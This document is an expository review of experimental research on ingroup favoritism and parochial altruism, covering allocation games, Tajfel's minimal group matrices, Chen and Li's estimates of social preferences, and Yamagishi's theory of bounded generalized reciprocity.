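# Ingroup Favoritism and Parochial Altruism in Anonymous Allocation Games

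## Allocation games, anonymous players and groups

Ingroup favoritism is the tendency to treat members of one's own group better than people outside it. Psychologists and economists often study it with allocation games, short experiments in which people divide real money under fixed rules. In the simplest version, a person sits alone in a booth with ten dollars and decides how much to give to a stranger. The two will never meet or learn each other's names, and the person knows only whether the stranger belongs to their own group or another. If people give four dollars on average to insiders and three to outsiders, the extra dollar is ingroup favoritism, whatever their motive.

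People favor insiders in allocation games. Everett, Faber and Crockett (2015), in *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism*, reviewed the experiments and found this pattern across many games and populations, both with real groups and with groups that an experimenter had just invented. Why people do it is much less clear, partly because under some rules a purely selfish person would also give money away, and might have selfish reasons to give more of it to insiders.

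### The games

The amounts below are examples, and experimenters vary them. In each row *g* is what a player gives.

| Game | Payoffs in dollars | Whose payoff still depends on another player's choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator | The dictator keeps 10 − *g*; the recipient gets *g* and has no say | Not the dictator's |
| Ultimatum | If the responder accepts, 10 − *g* and *g*; if the responder refuses, 0 and 0 | The proposer's |
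| Trust | Both start with 10, the experimenter triples *g*, and the trustee returns *r*: 10 − *g* + *r* for the trustor, 10 + 3*g* − *r* for the trustee | The trustor's |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 each if both cooperate, 3 each if both defect; a lone defector gets 7 and the cooperator 1 | Both players' |
| Public goods | Four players start with 10 each, and the experimenter doubles the common pool and splits it evenly: 10 − *g* + half of all contributions | Everyone's |
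| Third-party punishment | One player gives 10 out of 100 to another while a third player holds 50: 90, 10 and 50 without punishment, 60, 10 and 40 with it | The divider's, not the punisher's |

A dictator who cared only about money would give nothing. Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues (2021) report in *Economic Games* that dictators actually give 30 percent of the sum on average. About a third keep everything, a third give something but less than half, and a third give half or more. Because the recipient cannot respond, Everett and colleagues think this giving mainly reflects social preferences (the weight a person puts on other people's payoffs) rather than beliefs about what others will do.

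The ultimatum game adds a veto for the responder, which gives the proposer a selfish reason to be generous. Proposers offer about 40 percent on average, and responders almost always refuse offers below 10 percent. Offers alone therefore can't show whether a proposer who gives more to insiders likes them better or just thinks they are more likely to reject a low offer.

In the trust game, expectations alone can lead people to favor their own group. According to Thielmann and colleagues, trustors typically send half of their money and trustees return about 37 percent of the tripled amount, or roughly 1.11 dollars for each dollar sent. Because this is close to breaking even, a selfish trustor who believes that ingroup members return slightly more than outgroup members has good reason to send money only to the ingroup.

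In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting pays more whatever the other player does (7 against 5 if the other cooperates, 3 against 1 if the other defects), so in a single simultaneous round, expecting the other player to cooperate doesn't make cooperating profitable. It can still lead people to cooperate, because many are willing to cooperate with a cooperator but unwilling to be the one left with 1. About 47 percent of players cooperate, though the rate ranges from 5 to 97 percent across studies. The public goods game has the same structure with more players. In the version above, each dollar put in the pool returns fifty cents to the contributor and produces two dollars for the group. Players contribute roughly 40 percent of what they have.

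In the third-party punishment game, a third player can pay to reduce the payoff of a player who treated another person badly. For *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (2006), Henrich, McElreath and colleagues ran this game and the ultimatum game with 1,762 adults from 15 populations. In the table's example, which comes from this study, the third player gives up 10 so that the stingy divider loses 30. Overall, two thirds of the third players paid to punish a divider who had given nothing. The share was around 28 percent among the Tsimane of Bolivia and the Hadza of Tanzania, and over 90 percent among the Gusii and the Maragoli of Kenya.

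Whether a player can be rewarded for a choice depends more on their role than on the game. Dictators, responders, trustees and third-party punishers act last, so no other player can reward them afterwards. Trustees are a slightly less clear case because they are responding to a kindness they have already received. Favoritism in these roles is harder to explain by hope of gain than favoritism among proposers or trustors.

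### What anonymity and one-shot play rule out

Outside the laboratory, people can benefit from being generous. The recipient may be a relative, may return the favor, may tell the neighbors, or may retaliate if there is no gift. Anonymity keeps others from connecting a choice to a name, and one-shot play, which has only a single round, gives the recipient no chance to return the favor in a later round. Henrich and colleagues describe dictator offers under these conditions as a kind of altruism with no direct link to kinship, reciprocity, reputation or the immediate threat of punishment.

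Experimenters take care to make anonymity credible. In *Multimodal Imaging to Identify Brain Markers of Human Prosocial Behavior*, participants worked in individual booths and played each of nine prisoner's dilemma trials with a different partner. In the 15-population fieldwork, any research assistant present had to turn away while the player decided, according to the supplement by Henrich (2006).

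Anonymity doesn't remove the influence of habit. Everett and colleagues point out that one-shot encounters are rare inside social groups, and they suggest that people have quick prosocial inclinations because cooperation was usually in their long-term interest. Someone with such an inclination may give in an anonymous game just as they would at home, even though they know they will get nothing back. Anonymity therefore can't establish whether they give out of care or from an expectation of return that persists where no return is possible, and much of the later argument depends on this distinction.

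Anonymous players also still have beliefs about what others will choose and about what a decent member of the group ought to do. And because the experimenter still collects the data, players may give in order to look good to the experimenter. A double-blind procedure, under which not even the experimenter can match a choice to a person, addresses this last concern fairly directly. Thielmann and colleagues note that giving doesn't fall to zero under this procedure. Giving drops substantially when dictators have to earn their money first, but it doesn't fall to zero then either.

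These remaining motives are a bigger problem for studying generosity than for studying favoritism. A wish to look kind should raise gifts to insiders and outsiders alike, so it cancels out when researchers subtract one from the other. Motives tied to the group itself, such as a habit of helping one's own or a belief that insiders are owed more, don't cancel out. With ethnic or political groups, people may also want to avoid looking prejudiced, which would shrink the gap and hide real favoritism.

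Selfishness can also hide ingroup favoritism. About a third of dictators keep everything, and they look impartial because they give nothing to either insiders or outsiders. *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* (Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by having each person divide a sum between one insider and one outsider, gaining nothing either way. Because the choice doesn't affect the decider's own earnings, it can show whom a person prefers, but not how much money they would give up to act on that preference.

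### Minimal groups and real ones

Minimal groups exist only in the laboratory, where an experimenter sorts people by a coin toss or a trivial preference. The psychologist Henri Tajfel made this method famous in 1970. Members of a minimal group have no shared history or contact, while members of real groups have both. Böhm and colleagues studied real groups: engineering and business students, supporters of the rival German football clubs Borussia Dortmund and Schalke 04, Democrats and Republicans, and the Nyangatom, a small-scale society in Ethiopia that regularly fights with its neighbors.

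Random assignment to minimal groups makes the two sets of people alike, on average, in everything but the label. If they then give more to those who share their label, the label caused it, since there are no old grievances or differences in wealth for it to stand in for. This is a strong inference, but a narrow one. It doesn't say how the label worked, and a label could produce a little warmth toward fellow members or a little confidence that fellow members will be helpful. (Sorting by taste is also weaker than a coin toss. People who prefer the same painter might reasonably guess that they have other things in common.)

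With real groups, an experimenter can still randomize the recipient, so that a Dortmund fan faces either another Dortmund fan or a Schalke fan by chance. Any difference in what fans give is then caused by what they learned about the recipient. But "Schalke fan" also brings to mind a long rivalry and guesses about how the recipient would behave, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these from the effect of group membership alone. The experimenter also didn't decide who became a fan, so like-minded people may have chosen the same club. A lottery sometimes does assign people to real groups, as when an army assigns conscripts to units. Comparing them would rule out this self-selection, but it would measure the effect of membership combined with everything that came with it, including contact, shared hardship and past favors.

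Self-selection makes the field data harder to interpret. Among the Nyangatom, Böhm and colleagues found that people who put more weight on the payoffs of fellow Nyangatom tended to report more involvement in recent violent conflict, and that the link was stronger among those who were also more biased against the enemy group. Fighting may have made people generous to their own side, or people who were already generous and partial to their own side may have been more likely to fight.

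Favoritism also varies among real groups. In another of their studies, 236 Americans made choices about two pairs of groups from a list that included men and women, meat-eaters and others, and the two parties. One was the pair they saw as most in conflict, and the other was the pair they saw as least in conflict. They favored their own side slightly more in the high-conflict pair, with an effect size *d* (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) of 0.14. This suggests that how much a person favors their own group depends partly on the outgroup.

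### What "parochial altruism" runs together

Much of this research is described as studying parochial altruism, a confusing term because researchers define it differently. In the review cited above, Everett and colleagues treat it as a synonym for ingroup favoritism. In a later paper with overlapping authorship, *Economic games and social neuroscience methods can help elucidate the psychology of parochial altruism*, Everett, Faber and colleagues (2015) define it as greater cooperation within the group and a tendency to reject, derogate and even harm outsiders. Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann (2016), in *Parochial Altruism*, use it for the hypothesis that love of the ingroup and hate of the outgroup evolved jointly. One can accept the review's claim about ingroup favoritism and still reject the other two claims.

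The phrase also covers more than one kind of behavior. One is giving more help to insiders than to outsiders, as in the opening example, where nobody loses anything they had.

Punishing insiders less is a separate matter. Everett and colleagues describe an experiment in which fifty male soccer fans could refuse ultimatum offers from fans of their own team and of others. They refused offers from their own side least often and offers from fans of an antagonistic team most often. Accepting a poor offer is lenient toward the person who made it, but anyone who refuses also gives up their own share. A third party complicates the game because the offender and the victim each belong to some group. Someone who cares about insiders has reason to spare an insider who offends and to avenge an insider who suffers, and these reasons conflict when both are insiders.

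The game usually used to study harm to outsiders, the intergroup prisoner's dilemma, mixes harm with help. It has two groups of three players, and each player starts with two units. A player who contributes both units gives one unit to every member of the ingroup, including the contributor, and takes one from every member of the outgroup. On balance, the contributor loses one unit, the ingroup as a whole gains one, and the outgroup loses three. People contribute a fair amount, but a contributor may want to help the ingroup, hurt the outgroup, or both. A later version, the maximizing-difference game, adds a second pool that gives the ingroup the same benefit without affecting the outgroup. Players who still choose the harmful pool have a motive beyond helping the ingroup.

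A refusal to help outsiders is weak evidence of hate, because a person who is merely indifferent to them would also decline to help. *Negative and positive externalities in intergroup conflict* does count such a refusal as one possible expression of outgroup hate, alongside active damage. Everett and colleagues say that hostility to outgroups typically takes the milder form of withheld help.

Böhm and colleagues offer a formula that keeps most of this straight. Let a person's utility be

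$u = x + \alpha x_i + \gamma x_o$

where $x$ is the person's own payoff, $x_i$ an insider's and $x_o$ an outsider's. The weight $\alpha$ measures altruism toward insiders. Favoritism means only that $\gamma$ is smaller than $\alpha$. Hate means that $\gamma$ is below zero, so that the person would pay to make an outsider worse off, and at exactly zero there is neglect. Someone with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.3$ plays favorites and also wishes outsiders well. An average gap between gifts to insiders and gifts to outsiders is compatible with all of these.

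Across five studies and 2,156 measurements, 43 percent of observations combined concern for others with equal treatment of the two groups, and 8 percent combined selfishness with equal treatment. Mild favoritism appeared with selfishness in another 29 percent and with concern for others in 14 percent. Strong parochialism and all other combinations made up the remaining 6 percent or so. The participants were students, football fans, American survey-takers and Nyangatom villagers, and some were measured more than once, so these shares don't generalize to people in general. Still, several samples came from groups in open rivalry or armed conflict, where one would expect to see hostility if it were common.

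There are three main explanations of why people favor insiders. The simplest is that people care more about insiders, so they value a dollar going to an insider more than a dollar going to an outsider. The theory of bounded generalized reciprocity holds that people help insiders because they expect help from the group and want to stay in good standing with it. The evolutionary account holds that generosity inside the group and hostility toward outsiders evolved together, because conflict between groups favored those that had both. These explanations raise the question of whether an AI that learned its dispositions from human behavior would count humans as insiders or outsiders.

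## The view that people care more about their own group

If people put more weight on the payoffs of members of their own group, telling them who those members are should change how they divide money, even when the groups are meaningless and the person dividing gains nothing either way. Henri Tajfel and his colleagues at Bristol created this situation around 1970. The case for this view starts with their results, although one result fits it rather badly.

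### Tajfel's matrices

Tajfel described the experiments for general readers in *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination* (Scientific American, 1970), and Tajfel, Billig and colleagues published them for psychologists in *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (1971). According to Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments*, 64 schoolboys aged 14 and 15 guessed how many dots had flashed on a screen in the first experiment. The experimenters then told each boy that he was an overestimator or an underestimator (or, in another version, that his guesses were accurate or inaccurate), but they had assigned the labels at random. The boys went to the same school and knew each other, but no boy knew which of the others shared his label.

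Each boy then worked alone through a booklet of matrices. Each matrix had two rows of numbers, one for each of two other boys, whom he knew only by code number and group. He chose one column, and the two boys received the amounts in it, in tenths of a penny. He could never give anything to himself. The boys divided the money fairly when both recipients belonged to the same group, whether it was their own or the other. When there was one recipient from each group, a large majority gave more to the boy from their own.

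Brown (2011), in *Prejudice*, reproduces a matrix in which one row runs from 18 down to 5 and the other from 5 up to 18. Every column adds up to 23, so a boy could only decide how to divide that total between a member of his own group and a member of the other group. The average choice fell between 14 to 9 and 13 to 10 in favor of the ingroup member. This was well short of the 18 to 5 split the boys could have chosen, which suggests that a concern for fairness limited their favoritism.

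For the second experiment, 48 boys looked at paintings by Paul Klee and Wassily Kandinsky and said which they preferred, according to Age of the Sage's *social identity theory, henri tajfel, john turner*. The experimenters again assigned them at random, this time to a "Klee group" and a "Kandinsky group". They had also redesigned the matrices to separate three things a boy might be aiming for: the greatest joint gain, the greatest gain for his own group's member, and the greatest difference in that member's favor. A boy who preferred an equal split could choose the middle column. This is one of the new matrices:

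| Recipient | | | | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klee member | 25 | 23 | 21 | 19 | 17 | 15 | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Kandinsky member | 19 | 18 | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

Suppose the boy choosing is in the Kandinsky group. The left-hand column gives the Kandinsky member 19 and the Klee member 25. Both the Kandinsky member's 19 and the total of 44 are the highest available, but he gets 6 less than the Klee member. Each step to the right lowers the Kandinsky member's amount by 1 and the Klee member's by 2. In the middle column they get 13 each, and at the far right the Kandinsky member gets only 7 but is 6 ahead. So a boy who wants the greatest joint gain or the greatest ingroup gain chooses the left, a fair-minded boy chooses the middle, and a boy who wants his side to win by as much as possible chooses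 the right.

Each boy also saw the matrix with the group labels swapped. His own group's member now had the top row, and the left-hand column gave the greatest joint gain, the greatest ingroup gain and the greatest lead all at once. A boy who didn't care about the lead would choose much the same column both times. (Other matrices set joint gain against ingroup gain, and there the boys went for ingroup gain.)

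In the version shown above, the average choice of the Kandinsky boys fell between 13 each and the next column, 12 for their own member and 11 for the other. Brown points out that this left the Kandinsky recipient with 6 or 7 points less than he could have had, in return for coming out ahead, but most of that sacrifice only brought the two recipients level. The average is less than one column past equality, and it could have come from a few boys choosing large leads while many chose equal shares. A textbook at CNM, a community college in New Mexico, illustrates the finding with a boy who gives 8 and 3 when he could have given 13 each. Both options were available, but 8 and 3 is far from the typical choice.

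This result is hard to explain if people simply care more about insiders. In the formula from the previous section, with weight $\alpha$ on an insider's payoff and $\gamma$ on an outsider's, a step to the right changes a Kandinsky boy's utility by $-\alpha - 2\gamma$. If he cares about his own group's member at all, this change is positive only when $\gamma$ is below $-\alpha/2$. A boy who cared a lot about insiders and nothing about outsiders would therefore choose the left-hand column and let the Klee member have 25. Anyone who moves right must want fairness, less for the outsider, or his own group to be ahead.

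Another result supports the caring view better. When the boys chose for two insiders, they came closer to the greatest joint gain than when they chose for two outsiders. They gave the outsiders less in total than they could have, even though giving more would have taken nothing from any insider.

In 1973, Michael Billig and Tajfel told participants that their groups were assigned at random, to rule out favoritism based on a shared taste in paintings, and the favoritism remained. By Brown's count, researchers have replicated the basic finding more than 20 times in several countries. But the effect of a label alone can be weak. Brown also describes an earlier study in which Jaap Rabbie and Murray Horwitz randomly divided Dutch schoolchildren into greens and blues. Children who learned that a coin toss would decide which group won some transistor radios rated their own group more favorably.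 Children who had only the color labels showed no such bias until the researchers enlarged that part of the sample.

### Social identity and identity economics

In *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, Tajfel and Turner (1979) offered an explanation, later known as social identity theory, of why people would care about a meaningless group label. They defined a person's social identity as the part of their self-image that comes from the groups they see themselves as belonging to. They assumed that people want to think well of themselves, that belonging to a group can reflect well or badly on its members, and that people judge their group by comparing it with others. It follows that people want their group to come out ahead of relevant rivals and will act to make that happen.

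On this account the Klee and Kandinsky boys were competing for standing, and money was the only thing the experiment gave them to compete with. That would explain why they gave up some of their own group's money to get ahead of the other group. Tajfel and Turner distinguish this from ordinary competition over resources, in which people want the money for its own sake.

The theory also implies that people should discriminate more against a group they see as a relevant comparison. Turner and Brown tested this in 1976 by having children divide payments between their own group and others, only some of which were relevant to how well their own group had performed. On some choices, the children were less fair to the relevant group. On other measures, this held only when rewards were high, and the pattern reversed when they were low. This partly supports the theory, but the theory doesn't obviously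 predict the reversal.

Wanting one's group to be ahead is different from caring about its members, but the two are hard to tell apart in people's choices. Tajfel and Turner didn't write down a utility function. Suppose, though, that a person with weights $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ also gets some satisfaction $k$ from each dollar by which an insider leads an outsider. Their utility is then

$u = x + \alpha x_i + \gamma x_o + k(x_i - x_o) = x + (\alpha + k)x_i + (\gamma - k)x_o$

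Wanting one's group to be ahead has the same effect as giving insiders more weight and outsiders less, by the same amount. Identifying with a group would then change a person's social preferences, even if they felt no warmth toward its members.

George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton brought identity into economics in 2000. *Group Identity and Social Preferences* (Chen and Li, 2009) describes their model as adding identity to a standard utility function. Each social category comes with prescriptions about how its members should behave, and members lose utility when they violate them. A worker who sees herself as a loyal member of the firm may work hard unsupervised because slacking would feel wrong, even if she would gain from it. Akerlof and Kranton applied the idea to gender discrimination, poverty and the division of housework, and later to schooling and employment contracts.

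Ingroup favoritism fits this framework easily, since "help your own" is a possible prescription. But we can't tell from the framework what the prescriptions are or how strong they are. Yan Chen and Sherry Xin Li wanted to measure that by estimating how much a group label changes the weight people put on another person's money.

### Chen and Li's experiment

Chen and Li ran their sessions at the University of Michigan in 2005 and 2007 and analyzed the choices of 562 people, most of them students. The main treatment had 237 participants. Chen and Li showed them five pairs of paintings, each with one Klee and one Kandinsky, and assigned them to groups by their actual preferences. Group members then had ten minutes to chat online about who had painted two more pictures, and earned 100 tokens (one dollar) for each correct answer. Next, in a version of Tajfel's task, participants divided 200 to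 400 tokens between two other people. When one recipient was from their own group and the other was not, they gave the insider more. The difference was 32 to 38 percent of the total, or roughly 135 tokens against 65 when they had 200 to divide.

The last stage put the participants' own money at stake. Chen and Li used 24 two-person games across the sessions. In five of them, player B chose between two outcomes and player A had no say, as in a dictator game. In the other 19, A moved first and could either settle the outcome or let B choose. Participants played each game with a new anonymous partner and did not learn the results until the end. For each game, they stated what they would do with a partner from their own group and with one from the other group. As a control, 133 people played the games without being assigned to groups.

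To summarize B's choices, Chen and Li extended a utility function by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin. If A receives $\pi_A$ and B receives $\pi_B$, then

$u_B = w\,\pi_A + (1 - w)\,\pi_B$

The weight $w$ depends on which of A and B has more and on whether they share a group. Let $I$ be 1 if they share a group and 0 otherwise. Then $w = \rho(1 + aI)$ when B has more than A, and $w = \sigma(1 + bI)$ when B has less.

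"Charity" in this model is $\rho$, the weight B puts on A's payoff while B is better off. "Envy" refers to $\sigma$, the weight B puts on it while B is worse off, and a negative value means that B would like A to have less. The terms $a$ and $b$ show how much a shared group changes each weight. Chen and Li allow for some randomness in people's choices, so B is more likely to pick an outcome the further its utility exceeds the alternative's. They estimated these weights:

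| A's group | Weight when B is ahead (charity) | Weight when B is behind (envy) |
|---|---|---|
| Same as B's | 0.474 | −0.008 |
| Different from B's | 0.323 | −0.112 |
| No groups (control) | 0.427 | −0.049 |

Charity is 47 percent higher toward insiders than toward outsiders, and envy is 93 percent lower. The difference in charity is larger in absolute terms, because envy is small even toward outsiders.

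The weights imply that when B is ahead, B values a token for an insider at 0.474/0.526, or about 0.90, of one of B's own, and a token for an outsider at about 0.48. B will therefore give up a token if it brings an insider at least 1.11 tokens or an outsider at least 2.10. When B is behind, B would pay about ten cents to take a dollar away from an outsider and less than one cent to take it from an insider.

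In one of the dictator games, B chooses between 300 for A with 600 for B, and 700 for A with 500 for B. The second outcome costs B 100 tokens and gives A 400 more. With an insider, the first is worth 0.474 × 300 + 0.526 × 600 = 458 to B, and the second is worth −0.008 × 700 + 1.008 × 500 = 498, so B should be generous. With an outsider the same calculation gives 503 and 478, and B should keep the money. The generous share did go up when A was an insider, from 14 to 32 percent, but most people kept the money in both cases. These are the results for all five dictator games, with A's payoff first:

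| First option | Second option | Cost to B of the second | Chose the second, insider | Chose the second, outsider | Chose the second, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400, 400 | 750, 400 | 0 | 70% | 55% | 67% |
| 400, 400 | 750, 375 | 25 | 33% | 27% | 18% |
| 300, 600 | 700, 500 | 100 | 32% | 14% | 24% |
| 200, 700 | 600, 600 | 100 | 66% | 38% | 50% |
| 0, 800 | 400, 400 | 400 | 44% | 23% | 36% |

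The utility function predicts the direction correctly in every row, but it predicts the levels only roughly. In the fourth game, for example, it gives the equal split a higher utility than the selfish option even with an outsider (600 against 539), but only 38 percent chose the equal split.

In the games where A moved first, B could also respond to how A had behaved. In one of them, A could take 800 and leave B with nothing, or let B choose between keeping 800 and splitting the money evenly. Every B said what they would do if A let them choose, without knowing whether A had. Fifty-four percent said they would split with an insider, and 41 percent with an outsider. Across all games of this kind, sharing a group made B 19 percentage points more likely to reward A.

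People were less likely to punish insiders than outsiders. In one game, A could gain 25 tokens by making a move that cost B at least 600. B could then accept 400 each, or give up 50 tokens to make A lose 150. Eight percent would punish an insider for this, compared with 20 percent for an outsider. Over all such games, sharing a group made punishment 13 percentage points less likely. Chen and Li point out that Kendra McLeish and Robert Oxoby had found the opposite in simple bargaining games, where people punished unfair offers from insiders more. Leniency toward insiders may therefore depend a good deal on the game.

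The control group adds something that the percentages hide. Charity toward outsiders is 0.104 below the control level, while charity toward insiders is only 0.047 above it. Choices that maximized the two players' total payoff show a similar pattern: 66 percent with insiders, 61 percent in the control group and 52 percent with outsiders. Average earnings were significantly lower than in the control sessions when partners came from different groups, but not significantly higher when they came from the same one. So it looks as though dividing people into groups mainly made them treat outsiders worse than they would treat an unlabeled stranger. (The control group also skipped the paintings, the chat and the first allocation task, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean.)

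These figures are also averages over people who behaved quite differently. In the main treatment, only 39 percent of participants in each role made choices that depended on their partner's group. In an exit survey reported in Chen and Li's *Supplemental Material to Group Identity and Social Preferences*, 65.5 percent said that their partner's group had not affected their decisions at all. Participants rated their attachment to their own group at 4.0 out of 10 on average. The 47 percent increase in charity therefore probably reflects a large change in a minority, and doesn't describe a typical participant.

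### Experimenter demand and free generosity

Critics of Tajfel's experiments suspected that the boys were doing what they thought the experimenters wanted. If an adult divides you into two groups, tells you almost nothing else about the other boys and then asks you to hand out money, it is natural to conclude that the groups are supposed to matter. Harold Gerard and Michael Hoyt made this argument in 1974.

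Tajfel and Turner replied that an experiment on group membership has to mention groups. They added that participants who described their thinking afterwards had no shared idea of the right way to behave, and that the few who had guessed the hypothesis didn't always follow it. Their more interesting reply was that the boys could equally have guessed that the experimenters wanted a fair division, or that the two groups should cooperate to extract as much money as possible. If a slight hint produces favoritism so much more easily than these other responses, the objection doesn't explain why. This seems to me a good argument that favoritism comes easily to people, but it doesn't show that the boys cared who got the money.

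The same suspicion applies to Chen and Li's main treatment, perhaps more strongly. For each game, the screen listed a choice for a partner from "my own group" directly above a choice for a partner from "the other group", which could prompt people to give different answers. Chen and Li therefore compared two versions with randomly assigned groups, one in which each person played only with their own group or only with the other group, and one in which people made choices for both. Behavior didn't differ significantly between the versions in any game.

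This helps but isn't conclusive. The two versions had 64 and 32 participants, so a moderate difference could easily have gone unnoticed. Participants in both had also already divided tokens between an insider and an outsider in the earlier stage, and a banner on the screen kept reminding them which group they were in. Anyone inclined to guess the purpose of the study had plenty of clues. The financial incentive is probably the stronger protection against demand effects, since participants who wanted to please the experimenters in the last stage often had to give up money to do so.

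The other main objection is that Tajfel's boys gave away nothing of their own, so their choices can't show how much they cared. The same objection applies to language models when they divide points between others without giving up anything themselves. Turner tried to address it in the 1970s by having people divide rewards between themselves and someone else. They kept relatively less for themselves when the other person was in their own group. But Chen and Li note that this favoritism was significant only among people who had first done the version of the task where they gave up nothing.

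Chen and Li's own games are much stronger evidence against this objection. In the three dictator games where generosity cost B at least 100 tokens, the gap between insiders and outsiders was 18, 28 and 21 percentage points. It was 15 points in the game where generosity was free, so favoritism didn't disappear when people had to pay for it. The stakes were modest, however, because 400 tokens were worth four dollars and only two of each person's games counted toward their earnings.

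Other experiments with real stakes have given less consistent results. Chen and Li cite a study by Charness, Luca Rigotti and Aldo Rustichini in which people in minimal groups cooperated no more with insiders than with outsiders in a prisoner's dilemma, but did favor insiders when the groups were more salient. Catherine Eckel and Philip Grossman also found that just belonging to a team wasn't enough to overcome self-interest in a repeated public goods game.

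Chen and Li tested whether the effect they found depended on participants having chatted and helped each other first. They removed the chat from one treatment, and both the chat and the free allocation task from another. Without the chat, people reported less attachment to their group, but their behavior changed significantly in only one of the 24 games. Without either stage, 56 percent of participants treated insiders and outsiders differently, compared with 39 percent in the main treatment. Only 32 people took part in that version, so the increase may well be noise, but there is no sign that favoritism depended on the earlier contact. Chen and Li conclude that categorization alone is enough to produce favoritism.

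A group label could affect what people expect from others as well as how much they care about them. The weights in the utility function summarize people's choices, so someone who helps insiders because they expect group members to help each other would produce much the same weights as someone who cares about insiders. Toshio Yamagishi reinterpreted the minimal-group experiments this way, arguing that people favored their own group because they expected something in return from it.

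## The view that people expect returns from their own group

The boys in Tajfel's experiments couldn't give themselves anything, but each received what the other boys assigned to him. A boy who assumed that everyone would favor their own group therefore had a reason to do the same. Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues at Hokkaido University in Japan developed this idea into the theory of bounded generalized reciprocity. In generalized reciprocity, the return for a favor comes from someone other than the person who received it. It is bounded when people expect such returns only within their own group.

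### Why give when nobody will know?

People who help a stranger they will never meet again get nothing back from that stranger, but they can still benefit if others save their help for those who have helped someone. Mifune, Hashimoto and Yamagishi (2010), in *Altruism toward in-group members as a reputation mechanism*, point out that this indirect exchange works only if people can find out how others have behaved.

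News about how people treat others circulates mostly inside groups. The people whose help you need next month may well hear that you cheated a neighbor, but probably not that you cheated a passing traveler. Generosity toward insiders therefore improves your standing with the people who can return it, while generosity toward outsiders does little for that standing. This would lead people to favor insiders even if they were no fonder of them than of anyone else.

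Players in an anonymous one-shot game have no reputation to gain or lose, so the theory needs a further assumption. Yamagishi proposes that people don't work out the consequences each time, but habitually treat any group as a pool of indirect exchange unless there are clear signs that it isn't. He calls this habit the group heuristic. In *Social exchange and solidarity*, Yamagishi and Mifune (2009) defend it on the grounds that being generous when nobody would have found out wastes only a little money, whereas being stingy when word gets around may lose a person their reputation.

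This argument can be put in symbols, though Yamagishi and Mifune don't do so. If giving costs $c$, losing one's standing costs $L$, and the choice has probability $p$ of affecting one's standing, then giving is worthwhile on average when $pL > c$. If $c$ is 4 dollars and $L$ is 500 dollars, $p$ only has to exceed 0.8 percent. People who can't reliably tell safe occasions from risky ones do better to be generous by default, and they may carry that default into an experiment where $p$ is zero.

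People seem to bring habits of exchange into one-shot games. *The Social Exchange Heuristic* (Yamagishi et al., 2007) discusses prisoner's dilemmas in which the second player sees the first player's move before responding. Most second movers cooperated with a cooperator and defected against a defector, although defecting always paid them more and there was no later round. First movers expected this. These results show that people return favors even when they will not interact again, but not that they do so mainly within groups.

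When both players choose at once, each has to guess what the other will do. Imagawa, Nishina and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ingroup Favoritism and Outgroup Non-Cooperation in a Stag Hunt Coordination Game* that, under the theory, the habit removes people's wish to exploit an insider who cooperates, but they still don't want to be exploited themselves. They therefore cooperate with an insider only if they also expect the insider to cooperate.

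Yamagishi also argues that favoring insiders can sustain itself. Where most people do it, a person who does the same fares better than one who doesn't, at least as long as the group is closed to outsiders. Each person's expectation of returns from the group is then roughly correct because the others share it.

### Giving the allocators a fixed payment

Karp, Jin and colleagues (1993) tested this idea in *Raising the Minimum in the Minimal Group Paradigm*, using a version of Tajfel's task. They suspected that participants favored members of their own group to earn more for themselves. This tactic can't work, because one person's allocation doesn't affect what people in other booths decide. But it may feel as though it could when everyone's earnings depend on everyone else's choices.

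The researchers then paid participants a fixed sum, so that their earnings no longer depended on what others gave them. Participants still belonged to minimal groups and still divided money between other people, but the favoritism disappeared, according to *Investigating the Evolution of Ingroup Favoritism Using a Minimal Group Interaction Paradigm* (Durrheim, Quayle and colleagues, 2016). This result is awkward for the view that people care more about insiders, because a fixed payment to the giver doesn't make an insider's money less valuable. It is just as awkward for social identity theory, since participants could still have put their own group ahead.

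Durrheim and colleagues describe an experiment in which Jaap Rabbie and two colleagues told some participants that they would receive only what insiders gave them, some that they would receive only what outsiders gave them, and some that they would receive both. People gave most to whichever group they thought they depended on. Those who depended only on outsiders favored them, which is hard to explain if the group label alone creates a preference for insiders.

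Other results fit this theory less well. When Lowell Gaertner and Chester Insko varied whether participants depended on others for their rewards, men favored insiders only when they were dependent, but women favored insiders either way. The theory also doesn't easily explain why, in one matrix, Tajfel's boys gave a member of their own group less than they could have so that the other group's member wouldn't come out ahead. A boy hoping that his group would reward its members had no obvious reason to do this, though fairness could explain most of the sacrifice.

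### Hiding the giver's group

Unlike a fixed payment, changing only what the other player knows tests the theory without altering the giver's payoffs. Jin and Yamagishi (1997), in *Group heuristics in social dilemma*, did this with 78 participants, who played a prisoner's dilemma with an insider or an outsider. In the common-knowledge condition, both players knew each other's group, and each knew that the other knew. In the one-sided condition, the participant knew both players' groups, but the partner didn't know the participant's.

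Participants favored insiders when membership was common knowledge. When knowledge was one-sided, the favoritism vanished.

In the one-sided condition, the partner is still an insider and benefits just as much from cooperation. People who put extra weight on insiders' payoffs, or who want their own group to be ahead, should therefore favor the partner just as strongly. So should people who believe that insiders are nicer, since a partner's niceness doesn't depend on knowing your group. But a partner who doesn't know that you belong to the group has no reason to treat you as a member, so you should no longer expect such treatment.

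| Reason for favoring insiders | Both players know | Only the giver knows |
|---|---|---|
| Cares more about insiders' payoffs | Favoritism | Equal favoritism |
| Wants own group to be ahead | Favoritism | Equal favoritism |
| Thinks insiders are nicer people | Favoritism | Equal favoritism |
| Expects returns from the group | Favoritism | No favoritism |

*In-Group Bias in Trusting Behavior* (Suzuki, Konno and Yamagishi, 2007) tested in a separate experiment whether people hold the expectation in the last row. All 81 participants were recipients and chose whether an insider or an outsider would divide money with them. They preferred the insider only when the divider would know the recipient's group. So these participants expected insiders to be more generous to fellow members, not more generous in general.

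The prisoner's dilemma does not show why players stop cooperating under one-sided knowledge. They may fear that the partner will defect, or they may no longer feel that they have any standing to protect. The sociologist Brent Simpson also argued in 2006 that sharing a group makes people less greedy toward each other but does not reduce their fear of exploitation. If so, people should still favor their own group when they have no reason to fear being exploited.

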